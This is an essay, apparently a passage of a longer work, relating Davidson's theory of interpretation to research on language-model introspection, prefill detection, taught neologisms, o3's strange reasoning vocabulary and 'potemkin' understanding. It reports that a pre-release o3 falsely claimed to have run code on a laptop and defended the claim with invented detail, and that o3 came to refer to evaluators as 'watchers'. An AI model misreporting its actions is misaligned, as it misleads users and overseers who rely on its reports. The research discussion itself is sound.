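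The 2026 version of the paper compares planting the matching concept with planting nothing and with planting an unrelated concept, in case any disturbance would make the model accept the word. The model disavowed the word less often with the matching concept than in either comparison. Lindsey also tried planting the matching concept after the inserted word, while the model processed the question about whether it had meant to say the word. This had no similar effect, so the concept did not work simply by making the model favour bread when it replied. He also asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the planted concept had not destroyed its reading of the text.

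In Lindsey's graphs, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. The paper's figure of about 20 per cent comes from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a planted concept, with no inserted word to account for. The two abilities seem to use different mechanisms, because planting a concept worked best slightly past the middle of the network in the prefilling experiment and about two thirds of the way through in the detection test.

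The transcript was the same in every condition, so someone who had only the transcript would have given the same verdict each time. The model's verdict changed between conditions, so it depended partly on what the model had computed before "bread" appeared. This is good evidence that a model's statement about its own word can be more than an interpretation of the text.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model consulted an intention. Lindsey planted the concept throughout the sentence, not just at the point where the model was about to answer. The model may therefore have processed the sentence as related to bread and worked out afresh which word such a sentence would suggest, while still being able to copy the sentence correctly. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from rereading the raw text to consulting a finished intention, and the experiment rules out only rereading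 the raw text.

When the model accepted the word, it also gave an explanation of why bread had come to mind. In one case it found its own explanation too odd and withdrew the claim. No such explanation could have been right, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the concept. The model's judgment that it had meant to say the word depended on something inside it, but it seems to have invented the explanation. A gardener who asks a chatbot why it wrote "biweekly" may likewise get an answer that is partly grounded in the chatbot's earlier states and partly made up, with nothing in the tone to show which part is which.

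The planted concept also led the model to a false verdict, because someone else had put the word there. This error does not count against the model's being in a speaker's position, since Davidson never held that speakers are infallible. If a surgeon could stimulate Ana's brain so that she was about to say "bread", and then make her mouth say it, she would probably claim the word as her own too.

### Haggis and other tests from 2026

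Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same models because they don't have access to Claude's activations. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) came closest to replicating it in *From Simulation to Enaction*, using Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights are public. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. A model trained as an assistant usually picks a topic before it starts writing, and tends to pick the same one each time. In some runs, they prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". They told the model to finish its answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning.

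The model correctly reported the insertion. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a different request, "Describe haggis". The text of the answer stayed the same, but the model stopped reporting an insertion. Across five domains, including sports and chemical elements, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse swap made the model disown answers it had freely written, at least at some settings, in all eight domains where they tried it. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, so the model seems to check only when it gives its verdict.

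Asvin G. and Lindsey take the stored activations to contain the model's intended topic, but those activations also contain the user's request. After the swap, the model may simply have taken the request to be "Describe haggis", and any hearer who thought so would find "Haggis is" a natural way to begin. The swap therefore can't show whether the model checks its answer against an intention or against the question. The model's success before the swap is more interesting, because someone who reads a request to think of a food, followed by some remarks about haggis, has little reason to suspect an insertion unless he knows which food this model usually picks. However, he might notice that "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin, and the model might have noticed this too.

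The same paper found a second sign that models treat their own text differently. Five models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and each predicted the next token most confidently when reading its own answers. Llama's base version, which had no posttraining, showed no such difference. In another model, the difference first appeared with posttraining, and at first only for text in the assistant's turn. A model's reports about whether it wrote a passage need not draw on this difference. When the researchers transferred only the part of the swapped activations that tracks surprise and uncertainty, the model's answer did not change. All the information that changed the answer was in the rest of the activations.

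Most of the criticism from 2026 concerns Lindsey's other test, in which models try to detect a planted concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open models still often reported a planted thought, even when instructed to tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the detection of planted concepts in large open models, but the models often could not name the concept and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". A forum post, *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b*, reports a failed replication, though it tested only two concepts.

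A general sense that something is unusual would not explain the prefilling result. Planting a concept makes the model's activations more unusual, yet the model became less likely to disown the word, though only when the concept matched it. Another post, *Introspection or entropy?*, suggests a simpler explanation, that shifts between "yes" and "no" in the planted-concept test depend on how confident the model already was. The prefilling result is also evidence against this explanation, because an unrelated concept should shift an uncertain model's answers about as much as a matching one.

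Singh and colleagues also say that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states, as a person does when she thinks "that was a guess". The prefilling experiment does not meet this requirement. A circuit could compare a word with an earlier prediction without any such thought, much as a thermostat compares two temperatures. Lindsey agrees that he has not directly demonstrated representations of this kind. But Davidson doesn't require them. He rejected the picture of a mind inspecting inner objects, and asked only that a speaker should not need evidence about herself. A person can catch a slip without first thinking "I have an intention to say 'cats'."

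### Recognising an insertion by its style

A model can also disown a passage because it doesn't sound like the model's own writing. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models detect insertions in a less artificial setting. They wrote about 1,500 harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

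When the inserted text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where the text was. It never identified its own text as inserted. With more explicit prompting, it detected up to 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning.

A denial from such a model is therefore much stronger evidence than an acceptance. Suppose a developer has tampered with half of a batch of answers. If the model catches 35 per cent of the insertions and never disowns its own text, an answer it accepts still has a 39 per cent chance of containing an insertion. If it catches only 9 per cent, the chance is 48 per cent, barely below the 50 per cent the developer started with. Hearers normally presume that a speaker is right when she says "Yes, I said that", but the developer would need other evidence to presume the same of the model.

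The model's verdict often did not match what it did next. When the researchers inserted the start of an answer in favour of blockbusters, Opus 4.5 flagged the insertion but still argued for blockbusters in 28 per cent of trials. When they inserted a whole earlier turn, it accepted the insertion as its own but returned to indie games in 28 per cent of trials. In those trials, its preference for indie games persisted despite the tampering, but it did not use the conflict to detect the tampering.

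Style strongly influenced the verdicts. When a different model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, although this had little consistent effect on whether they went along with it. When the researchers imitated the target model's own answers, detection fell. In a separate set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 gave hidden formatting tags as a reason for thinking the text wasn't its own, and removing the tags changed its verdicts. Some models were also more likely to claim a piece of programming work as their own if it had succeeded.

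An outsider could use all of these cues. Someone who knows Claude's style well might spot a paragraph by another model, and anyone with the raw files could see the tags. A model that relies on them is interpreting its own answer, perhaps with great skill. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) describe a clear example from earlier research, in which a model had to estimate its own sampling temperature. After being asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the model generally said that the temperature was high, whatever the real setting, and after a "factual" sentence it generally said that it was low. The network never receives the setting as an input, so the model judged by the sentence, and another model could judge the temperature from it equally well.

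### When the reasoning has gone

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer. If the software deletes this text before the user's next message, the model has to explain an answer without access to the reasoning that produced it.

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), the research organisation Transluce described testing an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, without giving it a tool for running code. The model still claimed to have run Python programs, and in one conversation it said it had done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with more invented detail. Transluce suggested several possible causes, including that o3's reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in its context when users asked how it had reached an answer.

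Deleting the reasoning also deletes the activations the network computed over it, and the software normally has the network process the old answer again as if it came straight after the question. Suppose a model multiplies two long numbers in its reasoning and gives the correct product. Once the reasoning is gone, nothing before the answer indicates those digits. If the model checked the answer against its earlier activations, as Claude seems to have done with "bread", its own correct answer might look like an insertion.

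So the deletion of o3's reasoning explains why it couldn't truthfully report how it had reached an earlier answer, but not why it claimed to have run code on a laptop. A model that no longer has its reasoning could say so, and o3 sometimes claimed to have run code in its first answer, before anything had been deleted. Transluce's other suggestions, such as training that rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it, have to explain that claim.

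Some newer systems keep their reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic made this the default with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, though developers can still clear the reasoning. In very long conversations, software may also replace the older parts with a summary. So when two users ask the same model the same question about its last answer, it may have access to its original reasoning in one case but not the other, and neither user may be able to tell from the screen.

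### An old diary and a snatched pen

Suppose Ana finds an entry in her diary from ten years ago that reads "Lunch with R., biweekly from now on." Like the person with the old note about "the blue one", she has to interpret her own words, perhaps by checking how often they met in the following weeks. She can also use what she knows of her habits and any memory the entry brings back, but her conclusion is only as reliable as this evidence.

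A model whose reasoning has been deleted is also in this position, and is worse off in one respect, because its transcript has no visible gap. Ana knows that ten years have passed and will probably say "I must have meant". Rereading the transcript cannot recover the model's lost reasoning. Suppose the gardener's chatbot chose "biweekly" after reasoning that cacti need water twice a month, and the software then deleted that reasoning. The chatbot may well give the right answer about what it meant, but it has to work that out as an interpreter would, from her messages and the schedule.

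Next suppose someone has forged an entry in Ana's diary. She may say, "I would never call him Robert." She is judging by style, and a close friend could make the same judgment. Opus 4.5 is in the same position when it disowns a passage because of its phrasing or hidden tags.

But if someone snatches the pen while Ana is writing and adds a word, she knows without studying the page that the word isn't hers, because it isn't what she was about to write. Of these cases, this one is closest to Claude's in Lindsey's experiment. When Claude's verdict on "bread" depends on the activations that came before the word, Claude has a speaker's kind of access to what it was about to say, though an unreliable kind. Ana's brain presumably makes some comparison between the word and what she intended when she catches a slip, and nobody concludes that she has interpreted herself. So even if comparing a word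 with earlier activations is an inference from evidence, it doesn't follow that Claude is interpreting itself. Davidson contrasts a speaker's knowledge with the sort of evidence a hearer has to use, and neither the gardener nor Ben could ever consult earlier activations in a conversation.

The same model is an interpreter of "bread" if the user then asks what it meant by the word. The model meant nothing by it, because someone else put it there, so it can only say so or guess what that person meant.

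Lindsey asked whether Claude had meant to say a word, while the gardener wants to know which of two meanings it had in mind. A speaker could be right about the first and still have to guess the second. To adapt his method to her question, researchers could let a model write "biweekly" in a schedule without dates, plant the concept "twice a week" in its activations just before the word, and then ask what it had meant. If the answer followed the planted concept while the schedule stayed the same, and planting the concept after the word had no such effect, the model would be using information that no reader of the schedule has. If the answer stayed the same whatever they planted, asking the model would be no more useful to the gardener than asking another reader of the schedule.

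## New words that a model is taught or drifts into

The gardener can check her chatbot's explanation of what it meant by "biweekly" against the dictionary, which gives the word only two meanings. Nobody could look up "kel", the word that Davidson's stranger used for fish, so his listener could learn its meaning only from how he used it. A speaker's authority should therefore matter most when a word is new. Researchers have deliberately taught language models a few new words, and others appeared unplanned in the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 wrote before it answered.

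### Teaching a model a word

For every token in its vocabulary, a model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which it passes to the rest of the network when it reads the token. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new tokens to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They trained only the embeddings of these tokens and left the rest of the model unchanged. Anything a new word came to mean to Gemma therefore had to come from its embedding, combined with what Gemma had already learned.

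Each training example had a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ~wrong answer", then a wanted answer and an unwanted one. The name "~wrong" is a label for human readers, and Gemma received a single unfamiliar token. Another model had written the wanted answers, following an instruction to get things wrong, and the unwanted ones showed how Gemma normally replies. No example defined the word. In symbols, training looked for the embedding E that minimises the average of

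L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where x is the question with the request, y⁺ is the wanted answer and y⁻ the unwanted one. The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more probable, both compared with y⁻ and in its own right.

Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma seven words in this way, using 700 questions with three sets of answers each, and tested them on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers a word closed:

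(score with the new word − normal score) ÷ (score of the training answers − normal score).

For example, one word stood for a single-sentence answer. Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences normally and 1.9 with the new word. The training answers averaged 1.2, so the word closed 98 per cent of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers. The average for all seven words was 92 per cent. Five other words stood for subtler concepts, such as references to islands, and four of these worked about as well as a written description of the concept.

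Davidson's interpreter treats a word as something that makes the same contribution to many different sentences. At first, the effect of the new tokens depended heavily on the wording of the request. After training on the single phrasing "Give me a ~wrong answer", five of the words closed an average of 101 per cent of the gap when tested with that phrasing, 75 per cent across a wider set of phrasings, and 52 per cent when a request combined two of the words. Training on sixteen phrasings, some of them with "not", raised the last two figures to 96 and 76 per cent.

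### Asking Gemma what the words mean

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to describe the new words, which they had never trained it to do. They call this self-verbalization. To check a description, they used a test they call plug-in evaluation: they put the description into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it changed Gemma's answers in the same way as the word had.

The idea grew out of an informal experiment with the word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its answer included "lack", along with an invented claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The effect of "lack" was even stronger on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google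 model that had not been trained on the new word. Its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems to people unrelated to the original but has the same effect on the model.

To get fuller descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, some about what such responses were like and others requesting an instruction that would produce them. They wrote the start of each reply, such as "Okay, ~wrong responses are characterized by", and let Gemma continue. Gemini-2.5-Flash then turned the twelve replies into one instruction. The table shows how much of the gap each text closed. A figure above 100 per cent means Gemma went further than the training answers.

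| What the word asks for | New word | Description | Gemma's most effective synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | "voluminous", 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | "identical", 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "single", 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | "unparalleled", 33% |
| Refusal with an excuse | 95% | 76% | "nonfunctional", 44% |
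| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | "tiny", 24% |

### Same effect or same meaning?

Two sentences can have the same effect on a hearer without meaning the same thing. If Ben asks Ana for directions, she will keep her answer short whether he adds "Please be brief" or "My taxi is waiting". A plug-in test on Ana would score the two sentences about equally.

Something like this seems to have happened with "~wrong". When Gemma was asked what such responses were like, its reply described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Gemini turned Gemma's replies into an instruction that calls for random words, misspellings and strings of characters, and forbids complete sentences. A judging model rated the answers produced with this instruction 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, against 7.8 for those produced with the new word and 7.6 for the training answers. But the training answers came from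 a model that had been told to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, not to write gibberish. A string of random characters is also a wrong answer, so the description passed the test with the highest score in the table even though it misdescribed the word. Measuring the length and fluency of the answers as well as their wrongness would probably have shown the difference.

The descriptions in the table are also not entirely Gemma's own. Every request for Gemma to describe itself used the new word in its usual role, as in "Give me a ~flattery answer", so Gemma was often flattering the user while it explained what flattery-word responses were. It explained them poorly. Asked about them directly three times, it once described "a deliberate, almost robotic, and often overly formal way of speaking" and twice described a playful way of avoiding the question. None of the three explanations mentioned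 compliments, though Gemma complimented the user in the same replies. Gemini's instruction nevertheless opens by asking for a warm compliment, and it closed the whole gap. Gemini could have learned this from Gemma's behavior, as Davidson's interpreter does from a speaker's. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

Another weakness of the synonyms is that they seem to reflect where each new word's embedding started more than how training changed it. The researchers initialized each new word with the embedding of an existing one, "accurate" for the three words about length and "single" for the other four. They chose these as neutral, but Gemma's synonyms often echo them. For the "like" word, it offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", which had almost no effect when substituted for it. For "~wrong", it offered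 "small", "tiny" and "little". In one reply about the one-sentence word, Gemma called its example an "accurate" answer.

The one-sentence word provides better evidence that Gemma could describe what it had learned. When asked about such responses, Gemma described each as a single complete, self-contained sentence without introductory phrases, then gave the example "The sky is blue." The description came before the example, so Gemma can't have got it by reading its own answer, and nothing about "accurate" suggests a single sentence. A stranger reading the conversation would have seen only an unknown symbol. Gemma's description must therefore have drawn on the embedding. The researchers could have given the same description, but they would have used the training examples, which Gemma could no longer consult.

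By contrast, when Hewitt and colleagues taught a word by putting ten examples into the prompt, anyone reading the prompt could work out the meaning as well as the model could. Gemma closed only 46 per cent of the gap on average over five concepts, while the larger Gemini models closed 86 and 96 per cent.

It is hard to judge how surprising machine-only synonyms are. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and leave out the details, even though "lack" looks odd as a synonym for brevity. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of what the word suggests, and don't report trying it on other people. They can rule out that any stray word after "Give me a" shortens the reply, since "record" left Gemma's average at 42.8 sentences. Gemini also reacted to "lack", but this is weaker evidence of a vocabulary common to machines because Google made both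 models.

Even with a perfect score, Gemma would be an unusual speaker, because Hewitt and colleagues define the method so that the model can read a new word but can't write one. Gemma only encounters "~wrong" in users' prompts, and its trainers decided what the word was for. So a self-verbalization is closer to a hearer's report of his prior theory, which is how he is prepared to interpret the word. Ben could give such a report about "biweekly" without any authority over what Ana means by it.

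Self-verbalization would be most useful for a word that people couldn't define. The researchers taught the model one word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. English has no word for whatever such answers have in common. After training, the model produced them 67 per cent of the time when asked, compared with 28 per cent when it had only examples in the prompt. But the self-verbalization results cover only the seven words in the table, all of which a person could define in a line.

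### The odd words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI trained o3 partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. If an answer is right, training makes everything the model wrote to reach it slightly more probable, including any odd phrases. The software checks only the answer, so the reasoning can succeed without being readable.

In some chains of thought, ordinary English gives way to lines such as "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", an example quoted by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*. "Disclaim" and "vantage" sometimes recur ten times or more in one passage. When o3 worked on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, used several of the same words.

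How the words are used depends on the context. Readers can often make rough sense of "disclaim illusions of" followed by a noun. "Overshadow" sometimes appears where a noun should be and sometimes as a normal verb. The use of "marinade" hardly varies. In one set of transcripts, 100 of its 114 occurrences are in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

In March 2026, OpenAI described another group of words, which it found in a version of o3 from before its safety training. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early in training. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to people or systems outside the task's scenario that might check or score its work. Comparing word frequencies with web text works well for finding oddities like "illusions", but these words were much harder to find because each looks normal in its sentence. Researchers noticed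 the change only after reading a great many transcripts.

"Redwood" is the most instructive case for a follower of Davidson. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed a test to others, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took this to be a false belief about who had written the test. OpenAI is less sure, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In five test scenarios, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The model may have a false belief and mean by "Redwood" what everyone else does, or it may have a true belief and use the word more broadly.

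Radical interpretation starts from this problem. A British speaker can "hoover" with a Dyson without being wrong about who made it. An interpreter learns that she uses the word for vacuuming with any brand by watching her use it in many situations. The model also uses "Redwood" broadly, which favours the second reading. Asking the model "Who is Redwood?" might not help, because it would probably give the encyclopedia's answer, and someone who used the word more broadly would give the same answer if she took the question to be about the organisation.

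### Habit, drift, shorthand or meaning

According to one explanation, the odd words are leftover habits. 1a3orn compares them to the socks that an athlete happened to wear during a few big wins and now wears to every important game. Suppose o3 happens to repeat "illusions" after some good reasoning and then gets the right answer. Training rewards the repetition together with the reasoning, so both become more likely. If this is right, removing the words should make o3's answers little or no worse.

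If the words are instead a private shorthand that helps o3 think, removing them should make its reasoning much worse. 1a3orn adds that a working language should probably follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, as human languages do. Under this law, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/(r + b)ᵃ for constants a and b. Passing this test would be only weak evidence that o3's words form a working language, because text typed at random can follow a similar law.

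The shorthand explanation doesn't easily explain the repetition, since writing "illusions" four times saves no space. Shorthand in other models may also be learned rather than invented. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open model, has shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs" in its notes on a puzzle. But its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, needs two tokens for each abbreviation and only one for each full word. Since the abbreviations are quicker only for a person writing by hand, the model presumably learned them from human notes. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) takes a similar view of "Wait", a word reasoning models often use to interrupt themselves.

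A word might also help o3 without carrying a message. 1a3orn suggests that a stretch of filler could get the model out of a rut, as a walk does for a person. A reader of the post recalled chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind for mathematics. The chant works partly because of what "math" means, but it contains no information about the problem. Another commenter, Jozdien, thinks the words play no part in the reasoning but may give the network extra steps in which to compute. He expects o3 to do somewhat worse without them. He also points out that in any test that removes the words, a model may do worse simply because the text no longer looks like its own.

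Drift is a different kind of explanation, because a word's use can change without the word becoming more or less useful. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies drift in models trained by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training on checkable answers described above. The models drifted when they faced new kinds of task, which they couldn't solve just by getting better at something they already did, and they drifted differently in each training run. The paper also proves that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can expect to reach. But a limit on drift rules out some ways of solving a problem as well as some ways of wording the solution, so we can't tell from the proof whether any particular word helped.

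If each run drifts differently, each produces something like an idiolect, and a reader who has learned to follow one model's notes will have to start again with a model from a separate run. GPT-5 also uses "marinade", which suggests that it shares some training history with o3, not that both found the word useful independently. An idiolect can also change during a single run, as o3's use of "watchers" did, so when a late version of o3 explains an early version's notes, it is interpreting a slightly different language.

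These explanations compete only if they are about the same words. Habit is the most plausible explanation for the long repetitions, while drift explains how "watchers" got a meaning that readers can work out. One of the researchers who studied the transcripts has since reported that the repetitions came mostly from safety training, whereas the shifts in meaning were there before it, which is a good reason to explain the two separately.

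### When there is nothing to interpret

Davidson allows that the behaviour of someone like the stranger with the fish "may simply not be interpretable". He adds that the interpreter can rely only on the pattern of sounds together with other events, including what the speaker does next. On this view, o3's word "watchers" has a meaning because it fits a pattern, and o3 could be right or wrong about that meaning. If "illusions illusions marinade" fits no pattern, it has no meaning for o3 to have authority over.

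"Marinade" could be uninterpretable even though it follows a very regular pattern, because an interpreter can't tell what a word contributes if it nearly always occurs in the same phrase. English has a few words like this, such as "kith" in "kith and kin". Most people use it correctly without knowing that it once meant friends and neighbours, because they understand the phrase as a whole. But nobody has yet found a meaning for the whole phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

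A removal test also would not settle whether the words mean anything. If o3 did much worse without "vantage", that would show that the word had a function, but something can have a function without having a meaning. Clearing your throat, for example, may well improve what you say next. To find a meaning, an interpreter would have to connect the word with something in the problem, such as a step that o3 takes only after "vantage".

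Davidson's speaker intends a hearer to understand her, but o3's reasoning isn't addressed to the user. It resembles a note to oneself, like "ask M. about the blue one", whose intended hearer is the writer a few days later. Similarly, o3 reads its own notes a few hundred tokens later. That may be enough for the notes to have a meaning, but only if the later o3 interprets the words consistently.

There seems to be no systematic test of whether o3 can explain its odd words, and the informal attempts have not gone well. One person showed o3 five of the words, asked what special meaning they might have, and learned nothing useful. Another repeatedly asked a chatbot about "marinade" and got "must keep", "let this soak in" and various unrelated suggestions. Both tests may have been unfairly hard, because a model that sees the words in a new conversation lacks the reasoning in which they originally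 appeared. A person would also struggle to explain a single word taken from their old diary.

A third person put some of the words in a request for a sudoku. o3 ignored "disclaim" and "marinade" but commented on other stray words, such as "glitch", as though it had learned to treat its own odd words as filler. When someone else repeated the "glitch" request, o3 mentioned only that it wanted a "glitchy feel". This weakens the comparison, because a glitch-themed sudoku is easier to imagine than a marinade-themed one. Both users saw only a summary of o3's reasoning, which could have left out its remarks about the other words.

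Plug-in evaluation suggests a better test. Researchers could show o3 a passage of its own reasoning that contains "vantage" and ask what the word means there. They could then let o3 continue from three versions of the passage: the original, one without the word, and one with o3's explanation in place of the word. If o3 solved the problem as often with the explanation as with the original, and less often without the word, the explanation would at least have the right effect. Only OpenAI could currently run this test, because it doesn't release o3's raw reasoning, and its open model gpt-oss-120b doesn't use the odd vocabulary.

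A text can have the right effect and the wrong meaning, as the instruction for "~wrong" did, so the researchers should also check whether the explanation fits the word's other uses. They could blank out "vantage" in new passages, along with some ordinary words, and see whether a reader who has the explanation can tell which gaps the word belongs in. An explanation of "watchers" would probably pass. The test for "marinade" would need passages without the stock phrase "they parted disclaim", because a reader could otherwise use the phrase to fill most of the gaps correctly, regardless of the explanation.

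## Models that define a word correctly and then misapply it

A model's use of an ordinary word is easy to check against a definition, but nobody can check o3's use of "marinade" this way because nobody has a definition for it. The check tests whether a model meets Davidson's condition that a speaker uses her words in a pattern. If a model defines a word as the dictionary does but applies it differently, a hearer has to decide what the model means by it.

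### A definition as proof of understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin with how we test people's understanding of a concept. A teacher can't ask a pupil about every poem ever written, so she asks him what a haiku is. If he answers that it has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, she infers that he can recognise and write haikus. They argue that this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in a few systematic ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get the definition wrong, and all his haikus will be wrong in the same way.

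To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f. It gives each relevant string, such as a poem or a proposed definition, the value 1 if the string is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets the keystone right has understood the concept. A language model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, and could then match the correct interpretation, f\*, on the whole keystone but differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly facades with nothing behind them. They use a correct definition as the keystone.

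Their opening example comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to supply the missing last word of the third line in a four-line poem. The first line ended in "out", and the second and fourth in "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

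Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers, which seems too strong. "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", so a person might write it and notice the mistake as soon as someone asked whether the words rhymed.

To find out how common such failures are, they had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. Each model then had to use the concepts in three tasks. It classified examples (is this pair of words a slant rhyme?), generated examples under constraints (write an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity"), and edited examples (complete this haiku). The potemkin rate is

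wrong answers ÷ all answers, counting only concepts that the model defined correctly.

The rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 means that a model did no better than guessing, which gets half the answers right. The overall rate was 0.55 for classifying, meaning that the models classified about 28 per cent of the examples wrongly, and 0.40 each for generating and editing.

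A separate test measured whether models contradict themselves. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judged in a new query whether each was an example. The table gives each model's percentage of wrong answers in the three tasks and the percentage of its own examples on which it contradicted itself. None of these figures are doubled.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Contradicts itself |
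|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |

### What the failure rates measure

A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. The post also complains that doubling makes the numbers look worse, but in undoing the doubling it also halves the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled.

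Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a definition alone is too weak a test, so they tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. This result answers the worry that the models were merely reciting, but we can't tell from it how people would have done.

Some of the failures may not come from misunderstanding the concept. For Pareto optimality, a model had to generate a game as a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without using any number twice. Someone could know what "Pareto optimal" means and still get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate a game, while Claude 3.5 never failed when it had to write an example of a psychological bias.

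The classification results also depend on whose labels count as correct. Psychologists decided by majority vote which biases appeared in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with their labels 41 per cent of the time, but it misclassified only 9 per cent of the game theory examples, where the right answer is much less open to dispute. So at least part of the 28 per cent probably reflects hard or debatable cases.

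### Newer models

All seven models were released in 2024 or early 2025, so these rates shouldn't be taken as current. The closest comparison with newer models is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote valid and deliberately invalid examples of concepts, then judged whether each example was valid. On average, the models judged 94 per cent of their valid examples to be valid and 83 per cent of their invalid ones to be invalid. They contradicted themselves about as often as the seven older models did, but on different concepts, so we can't tell from the two averages whether models have improved.

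Scores varied widely around this average. Opus 4.5 recognised 87 per cent of its invalid examples, but Mistral Large recognised only 28 per cent, far below chance. Such a low score suggests that Mistral Large systematically misread the question, which asked whether a text was "an invalid example" of a concept, rather than that it was confused about every concept.

A model can also agree with itself and be wrong. One that treated haikus as having eight syllables in the middle line could pass this test perfectly. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that physicians had identified. This relation held only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it used more consistently were no more prone to mistakes. One possible reason is that a model inclined to answer "yes" will endorse its own work, good or bad.

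*KLEAR* (2026) also found the same gap between knowing something and applying it. It compared Korean questions that require the same knowledge but differ in how hard that knowledge is to apply. Even when the researchers supplied the knowledge, the eight models answered 63 to 94 per cent of the hardest questions correctly. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised every model's score.

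### Can models recognise a correct definition?

The models in the 2025 study were good at producing definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested whether models can judge definitions that someone else supplies. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing words with related ones. They expected models to accept the correct definitions but miss many of the subtle errors.

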